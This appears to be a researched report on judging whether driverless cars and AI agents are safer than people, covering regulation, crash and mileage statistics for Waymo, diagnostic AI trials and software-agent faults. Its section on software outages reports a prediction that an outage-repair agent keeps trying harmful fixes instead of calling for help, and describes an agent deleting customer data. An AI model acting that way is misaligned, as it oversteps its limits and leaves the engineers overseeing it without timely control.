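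The European Commission's regulation on automated cars sets a bar for some emergencies that no human could reach. Its formula for which collisions the car must avoid when another vehicle cuts in assumes that the car starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds. Elsewhere, the regulation assumes that other traffic takes 1.5 seconds to react. At 60 km/h, a car travels less than 2 metres in 0.1 seconds and 25 metres in 1.5 seconds. This approach is sensible because the human comparison limits the overall risk, and the regulation requires machines to do better than people where they easily can.

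Britain's Act, in the passage that Reed and colleagues quote, requires the government to write safety principles "with a view to securing" the careful driver's level of safety. It doesn't apply its test directly to cars, so the practical meaning of "careful and competent" will depend on those principles and on how officials apply them.

### The 2026 UN rules let manufacturers choose the driver

The UN forum adopted its new rules on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times gives January 2027. Neither date determines when the rules will apply in a particular country. Canada, for example, still has to put them into domestic law, according to Bennett Jones.

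According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules require a manufacturer to present a *safety case* rather than pass fixed tests. The safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

The manufacturer also has a lot of freedom to decide who that driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance in which the careful driver is a general concept and manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply it. They can use a reference driver, for instance by modelling how quickly a good driver would notice a hazard and brake, then checking that the machine avoids every crash the model avoids. Or they can describe how good drivers behave, such as the distance they leave to the car in front, and check that the machine does the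 same. Manufacturers can also combine the two approaches, and the guidance doesn't treat either as better.

It also tells manufacturers to account for national differences. Koopman and Widen put the death rate at one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A car that matched the average British driver would therefore be about 2.6 times as safe as one that matched the average American driver, and both averages include careless drivers as well as careful ones.

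This flexibility is reasonable for a first global rule, since there is no agreed model of the careful driver. The risk is that each company will choose a human driver its system can beat. Authorities could limit that risk by making companies publish which driver they chose and what the result would have been with the main alternatives. The guidance does at least warn that data on human drivers must be selected and interpreted appropriately.

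### The bar for AI agents

Reed and colleagues propose a similar bar for AI agents in regulated work such as financial services. They think the most workable standard is that an AI system performs "at least as well as a human would in the same situation". Microsoft helped fund the project behind the paper.

One argument starts from how the law judges people. Some rules require an outcome, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI failed to achieve it. Others require reasonable care, which judges normally assess by imagining what they would have done in the defendant's place. They can't do that for an AI system. If the standard is instead what a competent person would have done with the same task, other professionals can give evidence about it, much as doctors already do when another doctor's care is in question.

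Reed and colleagues recommend this partly because, as they acknowledge, most human activities have no generally agreed performance metrics, though they think regulators could set numerical minimums for a task like reading medical scans. They therefore propose comparing agents with humans without a measured human baseline, and expect usable metrics to come later. This seems fine as an interim standard. It can settle whether an agent handled one customer badly, but it can't show whether the agent's overall record is better than that of the staff it replaced.

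The phrase "in the same situation" also needs defining. An agent might decide 500 insurance claims an hour, or about one every seven seconds. A person given seven seconds per claim would do terribly, so almost any agent would pass. A claims handler with the usual half hour, who can phone the customer about a missing document, sets a much higher bar. The second comparison is the fair one because the agent replaces the service that this handler gives customers.

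Reed and colleagues also argue that businesses already accept the risk that an employee might go rogue, and will have to accept the same risk from autonomous AI. This argument works only if the two risks are similar in size, which can't be assumed.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets no human benchmark. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and their instructions must state how accurate they are. A company could declare that its agent gets 92% of cases right and leave the buyer to find out whether the current staff get 85% or 98%. The declaration would be much more useful if it also had to include the human figure, wherever one exists.

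For many agents, even the machine's accuracy figure may be meaningless. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that accuracy presupposes a correct answer. They give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so that no single decision is clearly right. Experienced housing officers would disagree with each other too. A regulator could still show a panel of officers decisions made by their colleagues and by the agent, without revealing which were which, and count how often the panel objected to each. This would give a rough error rate for both the officers and the agent, though it wouldn't prove that any decision was correct.

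Article 15 will not help soon. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and many agents will not count as high-risk.

### Is the human record too poor a bar?

Some critics accept that driverless cars are safer than human drivers but think that bar is too low. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard" and argues that investing in public transport would be even better, because it is far safer than cars with or without a human driver. It cites Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, who reported that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

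By that figure, a robotaxi would have to be 90% safer than a human driver to match the bus. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by the same 68% as police-reportable crashes, which is far from certain, their passengers would die at about 3.2 times the transit rate.

Robotaxis may still make their passengers safer overall, because most of those passengers might not have taken the bus. Suppose the transit death rate is 1 and the driving rate is 10. If a share *s* of robotaxi passengers would otherwise have used transit and the rest would have driven, their average risk without robotaxis is 10 − 9*s*. This is higher than the robotaxi rate of 3.2 as long as *s* is below about 76%. The calculation leaves out people outside the vehicle, who also face the extra risk from robotaxis driving around empty.

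A broader reply is that rejecting a self-driving car because it is only somewhat better than bad drivers leaves those drivers on the road. Someone who wants a higher bar has to explain how people will travel until a machine meets it. Until then, a person going home to a distant suburb at two in the morning will usually travel in a car with a human driver.

The transit comparison is much stronger when a city is choosing between the two. An agency that licenses vehicles can't build a railway, but a city council can decide whether a lane goes to buses or to robotaxi pickups. "Safer than human drivers" is the wrong test for that decision. The best alternative to an AI agent may also be ordinary software, such as a payroll program that applies the tax tables the same way every month. An employer shouldn't use an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the payroll clerk but more than that program.

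## How can a machine be shown to beat the human rate, and have driverless cars done so?

To beat a chosen human baseline, a machine must record few enough events, such as crashes, over enough exposure, such as miles driven. Waymo's cars have done this by a wide margin for crashes and injuries on city streets. They haven't yet been shown to do it for deaths or on freeways, and other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage needed to check their cars.

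### What a clean record proves

A car that has never killed anyone may simply not have driven very far. Suppose its true death rate is r per mile. It gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − r, and through n miles with probability (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is tiny. The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

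e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

The rule works for any rare event. If an AI agent has paid 3,000 invoices without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident that it makes at most one per 1,000 invoices, but we can't be that confident of any lower rate.

The rule also gives the 275 million miles that a car must drive without a death to show that it matches human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. For more common events, showing a match takes far fewer miles. A car must drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to match the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to match the rate of 190.

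The 275 million figure holds only if nobody dies. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Three deaths raise it to about 710 million.

Most safe cars would also fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. A car as deadly as a human driver has a 5% chance of passing, by design. But a car that is 20% safer passes only 9% of the time, and one 80% safer passes 55% of the time. A single death over that distance is therefore very weak evidence that a car is no safer than a human driver, although a clean record is good evidence that it is safer.

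### Why small improvements take so long to prove

If a car is only slightly safer than people, chance can easily hide the difference. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the miles needed to show that a machine with rate r₁ beats a human rate of r₀:

n = r₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁))²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the machine safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car with a death rate 20% below the human one, the study needs about 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to meet both requirements. Leaving out the 0.842 cuts the distance to 5 billion miles, but the study then has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

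The driving required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the human and driverless death rates. Showing an improvement a quarter as large therefore takes roughly sixteen times the driving, and slightly more because cars with the smaller improvement have more deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, which their hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive.

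A regulator can make the task easier by using a *non-inferiority* test, which Kalra and Paddock mention. It requires evidence only that a machine isn't worse than people by more than a small margin. If the margin is 20% and the car is really 20% safer, the gap to detect doubles and the required distance falls by three quarters, to about 2.8 billion miles. This test might be sensible for a machine with other advantages, such as a diagnostic system that ends a long wait, but it means accepting some risk that the machine is slightly worse than people.

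These distances are also minimums, because they are calculated as if the human rate were fixed and exactly known. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The rate in 2025 was 1.10, almost the same as in 2013, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

### What a software update does to the evidence

All of these calculations assume that the same driver covers every mile. A company that updates its software every few weeks has, in a sense, a new driver each time. Miles driven before an update may not show how safely the current version drives, but if the company excludes them, it has to start counting again from zero.

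The problem is much worse for deaths than for injuries. Waymo puts the human rate in its cities at 3.77 injury-causing crashes and 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a new release would need about 0.8 million miles without a crash of the first kind to show that it matches the human rate, and 14 million without one of the second kind. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it would cover the first distance in about two days and the second in about four weeks. The 275 million miles for deaths would take well over a year, and the software would have changed many times by then.

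Pooling miles across software releases can also hide a bad update. Suppose a new release doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes over the latest 20 million of its 270 million miles. The overall reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

Waymo defends pooling miles across releases by arguing that researchers do the same for other safety technology, such as automatic braking, and that smaller groups of miles give less certain results. It relies on separate tests to approve each release. Pooling is fair for estimating the technology's overall effect, but a regulator also needs the figures for the most recent few months, and Waymo now drives enough to publish them.

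### Comparing like with like

Bad counting can also make a comparison wrong. The main guide to avoiding this is the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which Scanlon and colleagues published in 2025. It lists the problems in comparing crash records and recommends ways around them. Waymo says the checklist is being developed into an international standard. The checklist's fifteen authors include two of the three researchers behind the insurance institute study described below, and several people who wrote Waymo's own safety papers. Some of the same people have therefore helped both to set the rules and to apply them, which is common in a small field.

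The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one driverless car averages a million miles between crashes where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first has cut crashes per mile by 25% and the second by 50%.

Waymo's own methods page describes an easier mistake to make, which is counting crashes instead of the vehicles involved in them. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits somebody has one crash in 100 miles and looks twice as dangerous, although all three drivers crashed once in 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi's rate with the first figure makes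 it look much worse than it is.

### The insurance institute's study

The most useful outside test of Waymo's record is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It used the crash reports that US regulators have required from automated-vehicle companies since 2021. The 1,692 reports up to December 2024 included many duplicates and covered 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also removed two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

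Most of these 736 incidents were trivial. The companies had to report nearly any contact, while human drivers generally call the police only after something more serious, and often don't call even then. So the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, and counted both groups.

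Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. The cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The result depends heavily on those judgments. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% worse than the human rate, while counting only the 25 definite cases would make Waymo 88% better. Neither extreme is a fair comparison.

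Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases, and concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. The percentages don't really support this, because the "no" group is so large. Across all 736 crashes, they imply about 180 with police involvement, which is more than the 159 counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the count rises from 64 to about 83 and the reduction shrinks from 68% to 59%. But police may well get involved in minor robotaxi crashes when they wouldn't for an ordinary car, so 59% is probably too low.

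### How much could be luck?

Even with perfect judgments, 64 crashes is a small number. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, the 95% interval for a count of 64 runs from about 49 to 82. If the true average were 49, a count of 64 or more would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and a count of 64 or fewer would be equally unlikely if the average were 82.

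Dividing by 50 million miles gives a rate between 0.99 and 1.64 per million, so the 68% reduction could really be anywhere from 60% to 76%. Uncertainty about the human rate adds almost nothing, because it rests on so many crashes. Chance clearly doesn't explain Waymo's advantage over the four cities together, but the results for single cities are much less certain:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference | 95% interval |
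|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

Austin's result is not useful evidence either way, because with one fewer crash Waymo would have been about 48% better than human drivers there instead of slightly worse.

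In San Francisco, Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, while the human rate covers a much larger urban area that includes Oakland. If crashes are more common on crowded city streets than in the suburbs, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

The types of crash also suggest that the cars drive well. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were rear-ended only 40% less often, and that difference could be due to chance. The researchers thought a Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. The study is far too small to compare rates for people outside cars. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times higher.

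### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's update of September 24, 2026 covers 271 million driverless miles through the end of June, over five times as many as the institute's study. These are the results for its five largest areas, which include Atlanta:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
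| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The data from the extra miles answer the question about cyclists that the institute could not answer from three crashes. In the same data, about half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle hitting another from behind. These fell by only 48%, while injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%. A careful driver can avoid running a red light but can do little to avoid being hit from behind by a distracted driver.

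The method comes largely from a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for each type of crash. The Washington dashboard cites this study for a 79% reduction in injury crashes. Peer review covered the method and the earlier data, but not the more than 200 million miles Waymo has added since.

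The 95% figure is the least certain because it rests on about three crashes. The Poisson interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a death or an incapacitating injury. If it can't get the report in time, it marks the case "unknown".

Those unknown cases might matter. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, finds four Waymo crashes labelled as serious with hospitalization in federal reports from June 2025 through July 2026 alone. The label comes from the company's report and isn't the same as the police category. Even if none of the four were among Waymo's three, adding them would give 7 crashes against 58 expected, an 88% reduction.

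### Injuries that people never report

Both comparisons have to account for the many crashes that people don't report. US regulators estimate that about a third of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo's cars have sensors that detect contact, and the company is legally required to report it, so few of its crashes will be missing. Comparing the raw records would make Waymo look worse than it is.

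Waymo accounts for this by dividing the reported human injury rate by 0.68 to add the missing crashes. The institute instead removes minor crashes from the robotaxi record, usually those in which someone complained of pain but then walked away. The two methods have different weaknesses but give almost the same result, with 82% fewer injury crashes by Waymo's method and 81% by the institute's.

The agreement is a bit less impressive for San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the lower figure only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction alone explains nearly all of the difference between the two baselines.

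San Francisco supplies more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers, so this one baseline has a large effect on the total:

| Human baseline | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| Waymo's own | 82% |
| Waymo's, without the correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Waymo's, with the institute's San Francisco rate after correction | 71% |
| Waymo's, with the institute's San Francisco rate and no correction anywhere | 57% |

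The last row is unfair to Waymo because it leaves out injuries that almost certainly happened and compares downtown driving with suburban driving. A 57% reduction under those conditions is strong evidence that the advantage is real, but its exact size is less certain. In its announcement, Waymo calls the data "unequivocal" and says that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries, but without the correction for unreported crashes, the number of injury crashes avoided would be about 510.

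Counting only crashes that set off an airbag avoids much of this trouble. These crashes are hard to hide, Waymo makes no correction for unreported cases, and nobody has to judge whether a passenger was hurt. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82%, with an interval of about 77% to 85%. This figure still depends on Waymo's choice of streets, but it is probably the best single measure available.

Insurance claims are another check because they don't depend on police reports. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. The reduction was 90% when compared with human drivers in cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. This second comparison partly addresses the concern that a robotaxi's advantage comes from newer brakes rather than better driving.

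### Empty cars

A robotaxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to injure. In the institute's study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and 81% of those damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the car had passengers. Some of the reduction in injuries therefore comes from the empty seats, not from how well the car drives.

This can't explain most of Waymo's advantage. Airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists also don't depend on who is in the Waymo, and those injuries fell by more.

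Empty cars also add to total driving. Waymo argues that the extra driving would cancel its safety benefit only if total mileage rose by more than 80%, which understates its case. At 18% of the human rate for injury crashes, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for every mile they replaced to cancel the benefit.

### Freeways and crashes without contact

Neither Waymo's figures nor the institute's cover freeways. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them during the institute's study period, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human record. That makes the comparison fair for ordinary streets, but it leaves out the roads where 22% of the human crash involvements happened. Waymo says it still has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

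California's freeway ban doesn't contradict the crash data, which don't cover freeways. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing isn't recorded as a crash, but it may still endanger road workers.

The crash record also leaves out crashes that a Waymo provokes without being touched. Boing Boing (2025) quotes a report of at least one such case in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo excludes them because police databases don't count untouched vehicles either. The exclusion is fair if robotaxis and people cause such crashes equally often. If robotaxis brake or stop in more confusing ways, it makes them look safer by comparison. Nobody seems to have measured the difference. Crashes in which another car hits a stopped Waymo do count.

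### Whose miles?

The crash reports are public, but federal rules don't require companies to report mileage, so the comparison relies on figures Waymo publishes voluntarily. The 68% reduction would disappear if Waymo's cars had driven only about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it claimed. That seems very unlikely for a company whose trips leave so many records, but a regulator shouldn't have to trust the company's figures. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring every company to report monthly mileage by place, and to separate miles with a human supervisor from miles without one.

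For other companies, missing mileage figures make any comparison impossible. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to include in the institute's study, but it didn't publish enough data to calculate a crash rate. Over 50 million miles, 41 crashes would be an excellent record, but over 5 million they would be about twice the human rate.

Crash totals without mileage can also make a company's cars look more dangerous than they are. Reyes counted 1,434 crashes involving automated vehicles in federal reports from June 2025 through July 2026, and Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of them. This is probably mostly because Waymo drives more than its rivals.

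### Deaths

Reyes, a Texas injury lawyer, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026. No investigation has established that a Waymo caused any of them.

NBC Bay Area reports that the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. A speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car.

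The second, in Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025, is the hardest to judge. By Waymo's account, its car had slowed to 8 mph for a right turn when a motorcycle hit its left rear corner, and another vehicle then struck the rider. Police later identified that vehicle's driver in connection with a hit-and-run charge. As Reyes points out, the charge doesn't explain why the motorcycle hit the Waymo.

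The third was in Dallas on August 7, 2026. An SUV hit a man crossing the street and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the Waymo had slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before the man struck its side. Police said nobody was at fault. The list may have grown since then. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, and that one person went to hospital with life-threatening injuries.

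A fair comparison counts all of these crashes, even though a person seems to have started them, because the human record also includes drivers who were hit while stopped at a red light.

Teoh and colleagues provide a suitable human rate. Drivers in the urban areas they studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate of 1.10, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts as two involvements. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, excluding the Dallas crash, which falls outside both the period and the five areas.

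Two fatal crashes against an expected six is encouraging but doesn't prove much. A fleet with exactly the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The Poisson interval for a count of two is 0.2 to 7.2, so the true rate could be anything from 96% below the human rate to 20% above it. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

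There is some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they can test only the crashes that people have, not new kinds that a machine might cause. The large drop in serious injuries is better evidence, since many of the things that seriously injure people also kill them. But the injury data wouldn't reveal a rare fault that kills people without first causing many injuries.

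If Waymo's cars have a third of the human rate of fatal crashes, they need to drive about 480 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that their rate is lower. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet will reach that distance around the middle of 2027.

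## How do AI agents compare with people, and what can the comparison not measure?

Outside driving, the best comparisons of AI with people come from medicine. AI systems now diagnose simulated patients much more accurately than doctors, but studies with real patients have found smaller differences or none. Even in a perfect study, an error rate measured on ordinary work would be poor evidence about rare disasters, deliberate attacks, or a system that pursues the wrong goal.

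### Simulated patients

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, identified the expected disease in 83% of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone with textbooks and online references identified it in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These results come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. Microsoft AI announced the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* on October 22, 2026, alongside a paper in *Science*.

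*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI then asks questions, orders tests, and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the patient's real doctors never ran a requested test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" had suggested that the test would not help. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

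Using an AI to grade an AI seems to have worked. When Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with five of the automated grades and thought four of those were too strict.

The choice of human baseline matters more. Physicians in the 2026 study scored 22% without reference books and 36% when they could look things up, as doctors can in practice. That reduced the ratio of the machine's score to theirs from 3.8 to 2.3. A hospital would also send patients this puzzling to specialists, and Microsoft did not test specialist teams, so 36% is probably too low a baseline for the hard cases. Emergency patients are more likely to depend on one doctor's first judgment, which makes the 80% to 47% result the more useful of the two.

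Every patient in the journal's cases also has a disease notable enough to publish, so the test can't measure how often the system would frighten a healthy person or order an unnecessary biopsy. It does count the cost of everything the system orders, and a cheaper version still scored 81%.

Other simulations had similar results. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* covers two of them. MIRA, a German system, worked through emergency records while another AI played the patient. AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, managed the care of actors posing as patients over several visits. In a third study, which WRVO (2026) describes, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the records of past emergency patients. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports the scores.

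| Simulation | What counts as success | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, hard journal cases | Right diagnosis | 83% | 36% |
| Microsoft, emergency cases | Right diagnosis | 80% | 47% |
| MIRA, 311 emergency records | Right diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% (four specialists) |
| OpenAI model, past emergency patients | Right or nearly right diagnosis | 67% | 55% |
| AMIE, 100 cases with actors | Appropriate plan at first visit | 95% | 72% (21 primary care doctors) |

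MIRA's lead of 9.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of cases. With 311 cases on each side, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. But the interval doesn't account for which four specialists were tested, and another four might have done better. A mixed team of residents and specialists scored only 71.1%. MIRA's developers also couldn't rule out that the models they used had been trained on the public records, in which case the system may have seen some of the answers.

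All of these studies tested AI models that are now out of date, which usually puts the AI at a disadvantage. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When Google's researchers added AMIE's special setup to a newer model, the setup made almost no difference, because the newer model already did nearly as well without it.

### Real patients

Real patients ramble, leave things out, and can be physically examined. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults at a Boston clinic chatted by text with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every chat and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but no chat had to be stopped. By the 3/n rule, no stops in 100 chats is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, which would mean about 44 stops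 across the 1,452 urgent visits the clinic scheduled during the study.

Two of the patients missed their appointments. Eight weeks later, doctors read the records of the other 98 to determine their final diagnoses. AMIE had put the final diagnosis first on its list for 56% of them and somewhere on the list for 90%. Physicians who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as good as those of the clinic's staff, and its treatment plans about as safe, but they rated the staff's plans more practical and better value for money.

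The comparison is not a clean one, and it is hard to say which side gained more from its flaws. The clinic's staff received a transcript of each chat, with AMIE's suggested diagnoses, before they saw the patient, so some of their diagnoses may have come from AMIE. However, staff said in 16 of 60 surveys that they had not had a chance to read the transcript. The staff could also question the patient again and often do a physical examination, while AMIE had only the chat. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the diagnosis counted as correct could simply be the clinician's own.

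A study of 98 patients would also probably miss a modest difference in safety, so similar ratings don't prove that the plans were equally safe. The study left out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, which are among the cases where a bad answer could do the most damage.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in this group. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. The trial tested people with AI help, not AI alone, but unlike the simulations, it measured outcomes for 9,347 patients.

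Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the range is from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

The officers with AI help wrote better notes, and the odds that reviewers judged their recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher. But their patients' health did not clearly improve, probably in part because about 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure anyway. Microsoft's 83% to 36% result might likewise lead to a much smaller difference in how many patients recover.

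Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their trial was too small to detect a modest difference in how many patients died or went to hospital. Only 31 did, 14 of them in the AI group. With events that rare, detecting such a difference would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

Some of the AI's errors can be counted without waiting for deaths. Reviewers judged 42 of 1,000 urgent warnings in the Kenyan trial to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 of those to be plainly so. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, though they often described them as mild. Judging these rates would require knowing how often a senior colleague gives unsafe advice on the same patients, and how often a cardiologist writes down something that isn't on the scan.

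### Software changes and outages

Software errors should be easier to measure than medical errors, because companies log their changes and outages. A natural measure is the share of changes to a running system that cause a fault, calculated separately for each level of severity.

Fault rates can mislead when agents make work cheaper and companies do more of it. Suppose a company's engineers make 1,000 changes a month and 3% of them cause a fault, which is 30 faults. The company then switches to AI agents that make 5,000 similar changes a month with a fault rate of 2%. The agents have a lower fault rate than the engineers, but customers now suffer 100 faults a month instead of 30. The extra features may be worth the extra faults, but the fault rate can't settle that, just as deaths per mile can't settle whether robotaxis help if they double the amount of driving.

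When a company's agent deletes a customer's data, the useful comparison is how often agents and engineers make that mistake with the same access to the same systems. The company may reply that an engineer could have done the same, but this is weak evidence because engineers can make almost any mistake that an agent makes. The reply helps little if the company's engineers delete live data once in ten years and the agent did so in its second month. If someone gave the agent powers that no junior engineer would have had, the people who set it up are responsible, but the mistake still counts in the record of using agents that way.

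Repairing outages is harder than making routine changes, and the worst cases matter more than the average. Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, proposes that agents handle outages first and call a person only when they are stuck. In response, Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work for many incidents. But he also expects that an agent will eventually meet one that is too complex for it and, instead of calling for help, keep trying repairs that make things worse. The engineers who finally arrive will then have to untangle both the original fault and everything the agent did.

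This is only a prediction, and engineers also make outages worse. But it shows how a company could be misled. The share of outages that agents fix without help might rise every month until an agent turns a ten-minute outage into a two-day one. Tracking the longest outages as well as the average would be a better check, though a company that has had only a few long outages won't learn much from them quickly.

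### Building a fair human baseline

Reports that give a human baseline usually leave out most of what a reader needs to judge it. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of AI systems that answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the participants. Without the time limit, a reader can't tell whether a human score of 70% came from people who had ten seconds per image or ten minutes, which would be very different standards for an AI system to meet.

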